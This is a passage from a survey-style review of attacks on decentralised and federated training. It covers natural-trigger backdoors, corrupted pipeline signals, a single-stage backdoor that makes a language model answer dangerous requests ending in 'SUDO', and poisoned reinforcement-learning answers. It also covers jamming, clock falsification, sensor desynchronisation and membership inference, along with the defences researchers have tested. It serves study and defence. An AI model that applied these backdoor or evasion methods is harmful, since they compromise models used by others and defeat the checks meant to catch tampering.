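A model with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a particular trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) used triggers that could occur naturally. In one test, a cough in the background makes a speech recogniser output "stop", whatever the speaker said. The malicious nodes compare recordings of "stop" with and without a cough and measure how the cough changes the model's internal numbers. They then add that change to the internal numbers for other words and train the model to answer "stop". Every recording keeps its correct label, so someone who listened to the training data would find no labelling errors.

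The main experiment spread the data evenly among ten nodes, each linked to all the others. Three nodes were malicious, and training lasted 20 rounds. The table shows how often the trigger worked on honest nodes under plain averaging and under five of the eight robust rules that Feng and Stiller tried. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, and FLTrust compares updates with one computed on a small trusted dataset.

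| Rule | Speech, cough | News titles, added phrases | Malware detection, altered readings | Faces, sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95% | 78% | 46% | 32% |
| Median | 87% | 78% | 36% | 46% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 79% | 42% | 40% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 79% | 8% | 3% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28% | 5% | 3% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 74% | 26% | 33% |

The median barely helped with speech and did worse than plain averaging with faces. Krum nearly eliminated the speech backdoor but did nothing against the news-title backdoor, so a hospital could not choose a rule based on a test of a different task. Attackers can also adapt by shrinking their updates to the usual size. When the malicious nodes did this, the speech backdoor worked 34 per cent of the time under Krum but failed under all the other rules.

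Accuracy on ordinary speech was 96.26 per cent with the attack and 96.35 per cent without it, so users would have no reason to suspect anything. Both figures are averages over all nine rules, so they do not show how much any single rule reduces accuracy. Krum could reduce it considerably because it discards every update but one.

The attack depended heavily on the number of attackers and the shape of the network. With one malicious node in ten, the speech trigger worked about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over the rules. With three it worked 51 per cent of the time, and with five, 82 per cent. Connecting the nodes in a ring reduced the success rate for three attackers from 51 to 15 per cent, probably because the backdoor had further to travel. Uneven data reduced it to 11 per cent but also cut ordinary accuracy to 65 per cent.

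Backdoor attacks can succeed even when a server sees every update. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) tested natural triggers, including sunglasses, in ordinary federated learning and reported high success under plain averaging, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and two newer defences. When Feng and Stiller ran the same attack in their decentralised network, it worked on 66 per cent of news titles but only 5 per cent of faces. The federated and decentralised setups also differ in other ways, such as how they divide the data, so this is weak evidence that decentralisation slows backdoors. One clear disadvantage of a server is that any backdoor it accepts reaches every participant in the next round.

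### Models exchanged in pieces

Large models take too long to send whole over home internet connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Machines that hold the same part of the model average only 5 per cent of their parameters at a time, once every 20 training steps, so averaging all the parameters takes 400 steps.

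Sending the model in pieces does not by itself prevent a takeover, because averaging treats each parameter separately. The calculation that produced 34 would work on each piece in turn, and the attacker would need 20 averaging rounds to cover the whole model. *Agora* also makes a takeover harder because contributors only send their values, and machines run by the organiser, a company called Pluralis Research, compute the averages. This makes a contributor more like a hospital in a federation than a neighbour in a ring. The average gives more weight to machines that have processed more training text, so a machine that could exaggerate its count would gain influence, as a hospital would by overstating its number of images.

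### How a corrupted signal passes through a pipeline

The Pluralis model is also too big for a single consumer graphics card, so the system divides its layers into seven consecutive stages and gives each machine one stage. Each stage receives activations from the one before, runs them through its layers and passes the result on. The last stage measures the error, and gradients then travel back through the stages. Each stage uses them to adjust its own parameters.

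One bad signal can make honest machines damage their own parameters. Suppose a model has three stages, and each multiplies its input by one parameter. All three parameters are correctly set to 1, so an input of 2 should produce an output of 2. A malicious second stage now sends −2 instead of 2, and the last stage outputs −2, an error of −4. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, training moves the honest last stage's parameter from 1 to 0.2 and the honest first stage's from 1 to 1.8. A corrupted gradient, by contrast, affects only the earlier stages in that step, but those stages then send worse activations in the next.

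Robust aggregation rules do not fit this exchange because they compare several versions of the same thing, whereas neighbouring stages hold different layers. *Agora* and similar systems run several copies of each stage, but each copy processes different text, so even honest copies send different activations.

*Go With The Flow* (2025) warned that machines sending random activations could stop such training from converging. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and tested a defence. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages, on 128 workers, with eight copies of each stage. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. The table gives the loss at the end of training, where lower is better.

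| What malicious workers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signals | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The defence places trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the signals from each stage and flags a worker whose signals lie unusually far from that average on any of four measures. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one. When a verifier catches a bad signal, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they don't flag the honest workers that received the signal.

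The checks missed the flipped gradient signs completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that attacks which escape detection do limited damage, and they prove that the harm is proportional to the detection threshold, provided fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious. Even so, a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability about 16 per cent lower on average.

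The checks did no measurable harm when nobody attacked. When three workers in eight were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the loss stayed within 0.02 of normal, but in two of the three text collections 16 to 18 per cent of the flagged workers were honest. With a model of about 4 billion parameters, the checks caught only 69 per cent of attackers and the loss was 0.05 higher than normal. The checks also caught an attacker that knew the method and imitated the running average, but false alarms rose sharply once more than 60 per cent of the attackers acted together.

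All these results assume that the verifiers are trustworthy, that honest workers run the first and last stages, and that everyone behaves honestly for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. A company training in its own data centre makes similar but broader assumptions about its staff and machines, whereas in an open network someone has to provide the trusted verifiers and workers.

### A backdoor from the middle of the pipeline

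An attack that wrecks training is easy to notice because the loss jumps. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether an attacker who controls only one stage of a model could plant a less visible backdoor. They split a 1-billion-parameter language model into four stages, each on a different machine, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and did not see the questions or answers as text, although *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) shows that an attacker at one stage can recover training text from activations.

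Before the shared training, the attacker takes the public base model, freezes every stage but its own, and trains that stage to answer dangerous requests whenever they end with the word SUDO. It then subtracts the original stage's parameters from the altered ones to get the parameter changes. During the shared training, the attacker adds a tenth of these changes to its stage every 25 steps, ten times in all.

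The finished model learned its financial task almost as well as a clean one. A separate safety model classified 80 per cent of its answers to dangerous requests as safe without the trigger, but only 6 per cent with it. Later safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60 per cent of requests. When the attacker added all the changes at the start instead of gradually, they were easier to notice and the same safety training erased them.

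Ersoy and colleagues tested no countermeasure during the shared training. The checks in *SENTINEL* look for signals that would spoil training, and this attack hardly changes the loss, so there is little reason to expect them to catch it. Each stage in the experiment ran on only one machine. If seven honest copies of the second stage had averaged their parameters with the attacker's, each addition would have shrunk to an eighth of its size. The attacker could have offset this by making each addition eight times larger, but a distance check might have detected that.

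### Poisoned answers

Nodes can also train a language model together by exchanging text. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the nodes write several answers to each question and share them. A simple program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and properly formatted and 0 if not. Every node then adjusts its model towards answers that beat the average for that question. The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage,

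A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If there are twelve answers and only the attacker's three are correct, each of the three has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7. That number applies to every word in the answer. An attacker can write a correct solution, add anything it likes to the reasoning, and have honest nodes learn both.

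Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested such attacks in *Hail to the Thief*, using four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of them malicious. After about 40 rounds of training, nearly all the honest models' answers to arithmetic problems contained a phrase the attacker had planted. Another attack made them treat 2 + 2 as 5 in about 90 per cent of relevant cases. A third made over half of their programs load a software library that the attacker might control, and a fourth more than doubled the length of their answers, which would make the models more expensive to run.

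They tested two defences. In the one that needs less computation, a node checks that each word of an answer is among the 50 that its own model ranks as most likely at that point. This stopped the planted phrase and the software library but not the false arithmetic, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation. It also requires all nodes to have the same model. The other defence uses a larger language model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge each answer. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 rounds. But the judge rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions and is roughly nine times the size of the model being trained. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96 per cent of honest solutions but let through 37 per cent of those with the planted phrase.

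Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues suggest a simple length limit. They did not test attackers that write answers designed to fool the judge. An operator that generates all the answers on its own machines avoids the problem but must supply all the computing power.

### Checking another node's work

The surest check is to repeat the work on a second machine. If both machines start with the same model, data and random numbers, and use software that always produces identical results, any difference between their results shows that one of them cheated. But repeating all the work takes up half of the machines, as Dolatabadi and colleagues note.

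Repeating a random sample is cheaper but less certain. If an attacker cheats in k steps and a checker repeats a fraction q of all steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The backdoor inserted from the middle of the pipeline needed ten corrupted steps. A checker that repeated 5 per cent of steps would catch it 40 per cent of the time, and repeating 10 per cent would raise that to 65 per cent. Checking a sample of steps works badly against attacks that need only a few, and if a check catches an attack after the model has been damaged, the model has to be restored from an earlier copy.

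Different graphics chips round numbers differently, which complicates the comparison because machines can produce slightly different models even without tampering. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this for a customer who hires an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to its final parameters and to evidence from the training run, and an audit committee replays the training and accepts differences within a set boundary. A careful attacker could still tamper with the model within any such tolerance. *OVIG* also does not cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state, which is the running record of past gradients kept during training.

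*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider show that it followed the agreed procedure without anyone repeating it. But checking the computation cannot reveal whether the data was falsified, so a hospital that trains correctly on deliberately mislabelled X-rays will pass.

### From small simulations to open training runs

Most of these experiments fix the attackers' share of nodes at a quarter or a third, so they show what happens once an attacker has that share, not how likely it is to get it. In a network of ten hospitals, an attacker could reach 30 per cent by breaking into three with weak passwords. A quarter of the contributors to the Pluralis run would be more than 80 machines, which one person might rent. In a network of a million phones, 30 per cent would be 300,000. The share can also be the wrong measure, since taking over a neighbour's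 model requires only one node with the right links, and the backdoor in the pipeline required only one stage out of four.

Results from ten nodes also do not carry over reliably to larger networks. Blagoev and colleagues argue that the number of nodes is irrelevant when nodes exchange answers, because only the proportion of poisoned answers counts. Feng and Stiller found that the number can matter when nodes exchange models. With 30 per cent of nodes malicious in each case, their speech backdoor worked 51 per cent of the time with 10 nodes, 34 per cent with 20 and 6 per cent with 50. But a larger network is not always safer, since the malware detector's backdoor still worked 30 per cent of the time with 50 nodes.

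In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in a run open to anyone with at least eight data-centre graphics processors. A validator tests a sample of the updates by measuring the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying each one. If an update reduces the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the validator lowers its score, since the participant may have copied someone else's work. The system also scales updates to the median size so that none can dominate.

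The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. The run therefore produced a capable model despite any attacks by participants, but nobody knows how many of them tried. A test based on loss would probably also miss a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged.

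Both open runs depended on a few trusted parts. In *Covenant-72B*, the validator chooses whose updates count. In the Pluralis run, a single gatekeeper checked the software of machines that wanted to join. The company's machines ran the first and last stages and did the averaging, which kept contributors away from the training text and the final error. This also brought back the weakness of a central server. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, because it could not have continued without the company's machines.

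## Experiments on delaying messages and falsifying clocks

An attacker who cannot read or alter an encrypted model update may still be able to delay it. If the system relies on clocks, the attacker can also try to give a device the wrong time. Researchers have tried both attacks on real radio and network equipment and measured how mistimed data affects models that combine readings from several sources.

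### Jamming one device during training

The attack in *FLINT* began by eavesdropping on the unencrypted schedules of a 5G network to recognise a model's family. In the second stage, Shuvo and colleagues used radio interference to block a chosen device's uploads.

To single out a device, the attacker has to know which transmissions come from it. A 5G network gives a phone a new temporary identifier each time it reconnects, which makes this harder but not impossible. Two identifiers in use at the same moment must belong to different devices, and one that appears just after another disappears probably belongs to the same device. In a ten-minute recording of three devices that used eight identifiers, this reasoning matched every identifier to the correct device.

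About five minutes of listening was enough to recognise the model family. The classifier did best on recurrent networks, which process data step by step (F1 score 0.98). It scored 0.92 on transformers, the design behind large language models, and 0.90 on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It sometimes confused convolutional networks with transformers. The overall score fell from 0.93 to 0.86 when the researchers did not fill in schedule entries that the receiver had missed.

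All these scores apply only if the device is training a model from one of the three families. The classifier rejected only 11.1 per cent of traffic from unfamiliar models or ordinary phone use, and assigned the rest to one of the three families. At that rate, if one phone in a hundred in a busy cell were training a model, the attacker would also wrongly target about 88 of the other 99.

The interference had very different effects on synchronous and asynchronous training. The table shows the results for synchronous training.

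| Model on the jammed device | Normal round | Jammed round | Increase in total training time | Final accuracy without jamming | Final accuracy with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 44 s | 243 s | 152% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Recurrent | 26 s | 195 s | 157% | 91.8% | 90.5% |

One silent device delayed all the others, but round times returned to normal as soon as the interference stopped. Accuracy barely changed because the server eventually received every update. The increases in total time imply that the attacker jammed about a third of the rounds in the first test and a quarter in the second.

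In asynchronous training, the server carried on without the jammed device, and the attack harmed the model rather than slowing training. With the convolutional network, a short burst of interference raised the loss to about 4, but it recovered within a few updates. Continuous jamming later left the loss 6.66 above normal. With the recurrent network, the attacker jammed only updates 39 to 45, but the loss kept rising until about update 60. Much of the damage occurred outside the jammed updates, when the loss averaged 0.83 above normal, compared with 1.47 during jamming. By the end, accuracy was 62.6 per cent, almost the same as the 62.8 per cent without an attack.

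Shuvo and colleagues argue that recognising the model makes this kind of targeted jamming possible. They did not compare it with jamming a device at random, so it is unknown how much the targeting helps. It may help little in synchronous training, because blocking any of the three devices stalls the round. In a group of three, each device also supplies a large part of the training, so losing one of several hundred would probably do less harm to an asynchronous model.

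As a defence, they compressed each update where possible and padded it to a fixed size. Padding to 5 megabytes hid the convolutional networks completely, but at 10 megabytes the classifier still identified 85 per cent of them. It identified every recurrent network at both sizes. Padding hides the size of an update but not the timing of the rounds, and overall 79.8 per cent of the padded samples remained recognisable. Padding also increased the amount of data sent by 14 to 89 per cent.

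An earlier study, *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022), simulated jamming attacks on ten radio sensors learning to distinguish two types of signal. Without an attack, the shared model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds. Permanently blocking one sensor's uploads reduced this to 84.8 per cent in the worst case, and blocking the server's downloads to one sensor reduced it to 63.1 per cent. A sensor that missed the downloads kept training its own outdated model, and the server gave that model the same weight as the others.

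The harm depended heavily on which sensor was jammed. Blocking an upload did the most harm when the sensor's own model was the least accurate, probably because its data was unusual, while blocking a download did the most harm when the sensor's model was the most accurate. Blocking the download to the sensor with the least accurate model raised the shared model's accuracy to 96.2 per cent, and jamming sensors at random did almost no harm. In the practical version of the attack, the attacker chose its victim by overhearing the models sent in the first three rounds. Encryption would prevent this, but Shi and Sagduyu suggest that an attacker could instead judge the models by watching how the sensors behave.

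Their server continued without the blocked uploads, so the interference reduced accuracy. The synchronous server in *FLINT* waited for the uploads, so similar interference caused delays instead. A company that trains inside one data centre avoids both problems because its machines exchange updates over cables.

### How devices agree on the time

Most devices keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. The rate varies with temperature and from one crystal to the next, so clocks drift apart. One computer's clock in the *SyncFed* experiment ran about 22 parts per million slow, enough to lose nearly two seconds a day without correction.

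To correct the drift, a device exchanges messages with a reference clock. The reference sends a message at time T₁ on its own clock, and the device receives it at T₂ on its clock. The device replies at T₃, and the reference receives the reply at T₄. The device then calculates

delay = ((T₄ − T₁) − (T₃ − T₂)) / 2

offset = (T₂ − T₁) − delay

and adjusts its clock by the offset. Suppose the device's clock is exactly right and messages take 10 milliseconds each way. If the reference sends its message at 0 and the device waits 5 milliseconds before replying, the four times are 0, 10, 15 and 25. The delay comes out as 10 and the offset as 0, so the clock stays as it is.

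Now suppose an attacker holds the first message for 8 milliseconds and lets the reply through normally, without changing either message. The four times become 0, 18, 23 and 33. The device calculates a delay of 14 and an offset of 4, and turns a correct clock back by 4 milliseconds. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so half of any extra one-way delay becomes clock error.

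The Network Time Protocol (NTP) synchronises clocks by exchanging messages over the internet. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) does the same on local networks, where special hardware brings clocks to within nanoseconds of each other. GPS receivers take time from one-way satellite broadcasts, and *State of the Time* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of clock security, describes how delayed copies of those broadcasts can mislead a receiver. The survey also points out that research has concentrated on network attacks and neglected attacks on the device itself. Someone who controls the operating system can set the clock to any time, and someone close enough to the hardware can disturb the clock's crystal. Both attacks are more of a concern for equipment in a factory or by a road than for a server in a guarded building.

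### Readings that do not belong together

A self-driving car combines camera images with scans from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The two sensors work at different rates, so the software has to decide which image and which scan show the same moment. Jellum, Bryne and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Syncline Model* that the position error caused by a mismatch depends on how fast things are moving. At 100 kilometres an hour, a timing error of a tenth of a second corresponds to 2.8 metres. For a warehouse robot moving at one metre a second, it corresponds to 10 centimetres.

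Software usually pairs each image with the scan that has the closest timestamp, as long as the gap is within a set tolerance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) shows how false timestamps defeat this method. In its example, a scan taken at 163 milliseconds carries the timestamp 183, so the software pairs it with a later image. Both readings are genuine, and their timestamps are close enough to pass the tolerance check.

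Researchers tested two object detectors and one object tracker on recordings of real driving. Delaying the lidar by a single scan, usually 50 to 100 milliseconds, reduced a standard score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent. The detectors placed cars closer to their earlier positions and missed some entirely. Part of the drop may reflect the scoring method, which counts a prediction too far from the car's true position as a miss. The tracker depended more on the camera, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73 per cent.

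Shahriar and colleagues also reproduced the attack on a bench-top car network and in a driving simulator, where it caused collisions and braking for obstacles that did not exist. The attacker must first falsify the car's shared clock, take over a sensor's computer or gain access to the software that carries sensor messages. All three require access to the car's internal systems, so someone nearby with only a radio could not repeat the experiment.

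Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks (Artifact)*, likewise found lidar much more sensitive to delay than the camera. Systems that combined the sensor data early in processing tolerated delay better than other designs. A system's tolerance for delay is still hard to express in one number, and Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, propose a more accurate measure than earlier ones. A model in a data centre would make the same mistakes if it received the same mislabelled readings, so the weakness comes from combining time-stamped data, not from running the model at the edge.

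Delaying messages can also mislead a model, even if no clock has been falsified. Many factories use machine learning to detect intruders on their networks. The software divides traffic into short windows, calculates a few statistics for each and classifies it as normal or malicious. If the windows last two seconds, a delay of 0.2 seconds moves a packet sent at 1.9 seconds from the first window to the second. This changes the number of packets, their total size and the average gap between them in both windows.

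Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested an intruder that shifts its own packets across these boundaries. The intruder never queries the detector and needs to estimate only the windows' length and start times. The table shows a selection from 14 categories of intrusion in two collections of recorded traffic. Each figure is the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection when the intruder could shift packets by up to one second.

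| Recorded traffic and type of intrusion | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The attack had almost no effect in five of the seven ToN-IoT categories. It works only on traffic that spans several windows and has packets near the boundaries. The denial-of-service traffic in DataSense was of this kind because it consisted of slow, sparse connections instead of a flood. Some of the success there came from windows that the shift had emptied, which left the detector nothing to classify. For ordinary denial of service, the neural network missed 91 per cent of the windows it had previously caught but still classified 92 per cent of all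 windows correctly, so its overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Larger shifts were easier to detect. A check that compared packets with their expected timing missed 92 per cent of the altered backdoor traffic when shifts were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34 per cent when they could be up to one second. Ennaji and colleagues changed the timestamps in recorded traffic and did not run the slowed intrusions on live machines, so the test does not show whether the intrusions would still have succeeded. A central monitoring service that uses fixed windows has the same weakness.

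### A base station that loses its clock

False time can also cut devices off from the network they train over. In many newer 5G systems, the radio unit that exchanges signals with phones is separate from the computer that processes those signals, and the two need closely matched clocks. In *TIMESAFE*, Groen, Di Valerio and colleagues (2024) tested a private 5G network in which both got their time from a master clock over a shared local network. Their attacker controlled one other computer on the local network and sent false messages that made devices treat it as the best clock. It then provided no time, so the devices relied on their own crystal oscillators, which drifted.

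The result depended on a setting in the network switch. With the first setting, the false messages made the processing computer lose the master clock. Nothing visible happened for the first 380 seconds of the attack. Then the download speed of a connected phone fell by half, and it kept falling until the connection failed a little over two minutes later. The network recovered by itself when the attack stopped. With the second setting, which let the false messages reach every machine, the radio unit crashed after about two seconds and worked again only after somebody restarted it by hand. Groen and colleagues note that this crash may be specific to the model of radio they used.

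A second attack repeats old timing messages. A correctly configured switch blocked it on the real network, so the researchers tested it on a replica made of desktop computers. In the replica, measured delays rose from the normal 25–45 nanoseconds to more than 20 million nanoseconds.

Nobody was training a model over this base station, but any device doing so would have lost its connection, as would every other device in the cell. The effect on a synchronous training round would have been much the same as jamming. The attacker needs access to the operator's equipment, but some of it is on rooftops, on pavements and in basements. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on PTP in data centres, so central services are not immune, although outsiders have more trouble reaching their networks.

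### Timestamps that decide a node's influence

Jamming and clock errors come together in systems that weight updates by age. In *SyncFed*, each client records the time when it finishes training, and the server gives the update a freshness weight of

λₙ = e^(−γ(Tₛ − Tₙ))

where Tₛ is the server's time, Tₙ is the client's timestamp and γ sets how quickly an update loses influence. The server multiplies this weight by the client's number of examples and then averages the models as usual.

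In the test, three clients trained a model to recognise drivers' emotions. Simulated network delays matched those between a server in Frankfurt and clients in Paris, Barcelona and Tokyo. Over 20 rounds, accuracy rose faster than with plain averaging and reached 66 per cent. This is limited evidence for the method, and the experiment did not include an attacker.

The formula implies that an attacker could target the clock, though no experiment here has tested this. The three hospitals in the first section have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images. If their updates are equally fresh, the largest hospital has 60 per cent of the influence. If γ is 0.1 per second and an attacker sets that hospital's clock back by 20 seconds, its weight is multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14, and its influence falls to 17 per cent. The attack doesn't change the hospital's model or data, and a filter for unusual updates would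 not detect it.

A dishonest hospital can exploit the formula more easily, because it can write any timestamp. If the smallest hospital dates its update 20 seconds into the future, its weight rises to 7.4 and its influence rises from 10 to 45 per cent. The server could prevent this by rejecting future timestamps or limiting the weight to 1. An error in the server's clock does no harm, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels out in the average.

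*SyncFed* uses a device's local time if the synchronisation software is unavailable, so an attacker might only need to block synchronisation and wait for the clock to drift. If the clock drifts by two seconds a day, however, the attack would take days to have much effect with the value of γ in the example. Counting model versions instead of seconds protects against false timestamps but not against delays, because a jammed update will still look old.

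### Authentication, second routes and spare clocks

Authentication would stop the false timing messages in the base station test, but not the 8-millisecond delay in the earlier example. It also gives no protection against a reference clock that an attacker controls.

Whether authentication disrupts timing too much depends on how precise the clocks need to be. Groen and colleagues cite tests in which authentication in software added at least 70 microseconds of delay, and others in which it made clocks vary by 118 to 571 nanoseconds per network hop. These effects would not matter in a federation that measures the age of updates in seconds, but they could be too large for a base station. Doing the cryptography in hardware means buying new equipment. The PTP standard has included optional security features for years, but operators of these open, multi-vendor 5G networks have not widely adopted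 them.

Ennaji and colleagues describe PTPsec, a method that checks for unequal paths to detect delays and correct for them. With a single route, a device cannot tell a one-way delay from an error in its own clock. With two routes, it can send a message out by one and back by the other, timing the whole trip on one clock. It then repeats the trip in the opposite direction and compares the times to see whether the two routes are unequal in the same way. The method needs a second route that the attacker does not control, because adding the same one-way delay to both routes would leave the two trips equally long. A factory can install another cable, but a phone with one radio link has no second route.

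A device that queries five reference clocks and uses the median reading can tolerate two wrong ones, much as robust aggregation uses the median to limit the effect of outliers. The protection is weaker if all five readings pass through the same router, since an attacker there can delay them all. The clocks may also be less independent than they seem. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research showing that a few malicious servers in the public NTP pool could disrupt clocks across a continent. A GPS receiver on each device provides the time without using the network, but an attacker can jam or imitate GPS signals.

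Monitoring can show when these protections have failed. Groen and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise malicious timing messages, and it correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the traffic in a recording of the attack that crashed the radio unit. A convolutional network had scored almost as well in early laboratory tests, at 97.9 per cent, but it failed when the attacks varied in duration. The transformer caught only about two-thirds of the malicious traffic from a type of attack it had not been trained on. Because the radio unit crashes in two seconds, the response to an alarm would need to be automatic.

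### Deadlines and buffers

A training server can also limit the harm by setting a deadline for each round. A 60-second deadline would have shortened the jammed rounds in the first *FLINT* test from 243 seconds to 60. With a third of the rounds jammed, the average round would have fallen from about 110 seconds to 49.

With a deadline, the server trains without the jammed device in those rounds. If that device belongs to a hospital with unusual patients, the model may learn little about them. Of the uploads blocked in Shi and Sagduyu's simulation, losing those from the sensor with unusual data did the most harm. Deadlines also reduce the number of honest participants, which can leave too few in a round for robust aggregation to work well. A server could extend the deadline for a device that has missed several rounds, but an attacker could then use the extension to slow training again.

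Buffering suits asynchronous training. With a buffer of ten updates, a single stale update has a tenth of the influence on each change to the model. Shuvo and colleagues did not test a buffer, so its effect on the long rise in loss they measured is unknown. A buffer would not restore the missing data, because it would fill up with updates from the other devices.

A buffer helps when sensor messages arrive late with correct timestamps, because the software can wait for the right pair. A car can wait only briefly, since at 100 kilometres an hour it travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. Waiting does not help when the timestamps are false, because the software already has a pair that appears to match.

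## Simulations of membership inference by peers

A hospital can follow the training protocol exactly and still search the models it receives for traces of other hospitals' patients. Researchers who have simulated this kind of attack disagree about whether removing the central server makes it easier. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that it does. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* that decentralised learning generally leaks less. Most of the disagreement comes from the two groups' very different assumptions about what an attacker can observe.

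### How a model gives away its training data

In training, a model learns patterns that also apply to new examples, such as the look of fluid in a lung, and patterns that occur only in the training set, such as a fold in one patient's gown. It is therefore usually more accurate and more confident on records it trained on than on new ones. The difference in accuracy is its generalisation error.

Even a crude attack can exploit this difference by guessing that a record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. If a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of its training records and 75 per cent of new ones, the attacker guesses correctly for 95 per cent of members and 25 per cent of non-members. With equal numbers of each, the attacker is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

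Pasquini and colleagues used a finer score, as did Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*. This score, the modified prediction entropy, is

M = −(1 − p_y) · log p_y − Σ_{k ≠ y} p_k · log(1 − p_k)

where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true label y, p_k is the probability it gives to each other label k, and log is the natural logarithm. A low score means that the model is confident and right. With only two labels, the formula reduces to −2(1 − p_y) · log p_y. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.95, the score is 2 × 0.05 × 0.051, or about 0.005. If it gives 0.60, the score is 2 × 0.40 × 0.511, or about 0.41. An attacker with a threshold of 0.1 would call the first record a member and the second a non-member. Ordinary entropy measures only confidence, so it can't tell a confident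 right answer from a confident wrong one. The modified version gives a score of 5.7 when the model puts 0.95 on the wrong label.

Researchers usually report attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. They may also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly labelling no more than, for example, 1 per cent of non-members as members. Random guessing at that limit would find 1 per cent of members. The second measure matters more to an attacker who wants to be sure that a few particular people are members.

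An attack that does well on either measure can still flag mostly non-members in practice if members are rare. Suppose an attack finds 16 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 160 members and 10 non-members, so 94 per cent of the people it flags are members. If the attacker instead checks 10,000 residents of a city, of whom 100 were patients in the training set, it flags 16 of those patients and 99 other people, so only 14 per cent of the people it flags are members.

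### What a neighbour sees

In the chain of five users that Pasquini and colleagues describe, an update from the far end reaches the first user at 1/54 of its original strength. The first user's model therefore fits that user's data and the nearest neighbour's data best, and its error on the other users' data rises with distance. The researchers call this local generalisation. A federated server avoids the problem by combining every participant's update directly in each round.

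To measure the effect, the researchers trained image classifiers in simulated networks. One had 36 users with four neighbours each, and another had 32 users with links taken from a real social network. The attacker ran membership inference on its neighbours' individual models, and a participant in an equivalent federation ran it on the shared model. Because the two systems learn at different speeds, the researchers compared them at the same generalisation error.

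When that error was close to zero, the attack on the shared model did little better than chance, but the attack on neighbours' models still worked. The gap between the two attacks closed by the end of training, once all the models had become the same. Pasquini and colleagues plot this gap over the course of training, averaged over 16 runs, but do not give a single figure for it. Giving each user more neighbours reduced the leak, and adding users without adding neighbours increased it. A test with film reviews instead of images gave consistent results.

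An attacker can also compare its neighbours' models with each other to isolate what is distinctive about one of them. If it holds m models, including its own and the victim's, it calculates

isolated model = m · (victim's model) − (sum of the other m − 1 models)

If one parameter is 0.5 in the victim's model, 0.3 in the attacker's and 0.4 in another neighbour's, the attacker calculates 3 × 0.5 − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.8, which exaggerates the victim's difference from the other two. This made the membership attack stronger late in training, when the models were similar. Early in training, the other models gave a poor estimate of what the victim's model had in common with them, and the attacker did better by testing the victim's model as received.

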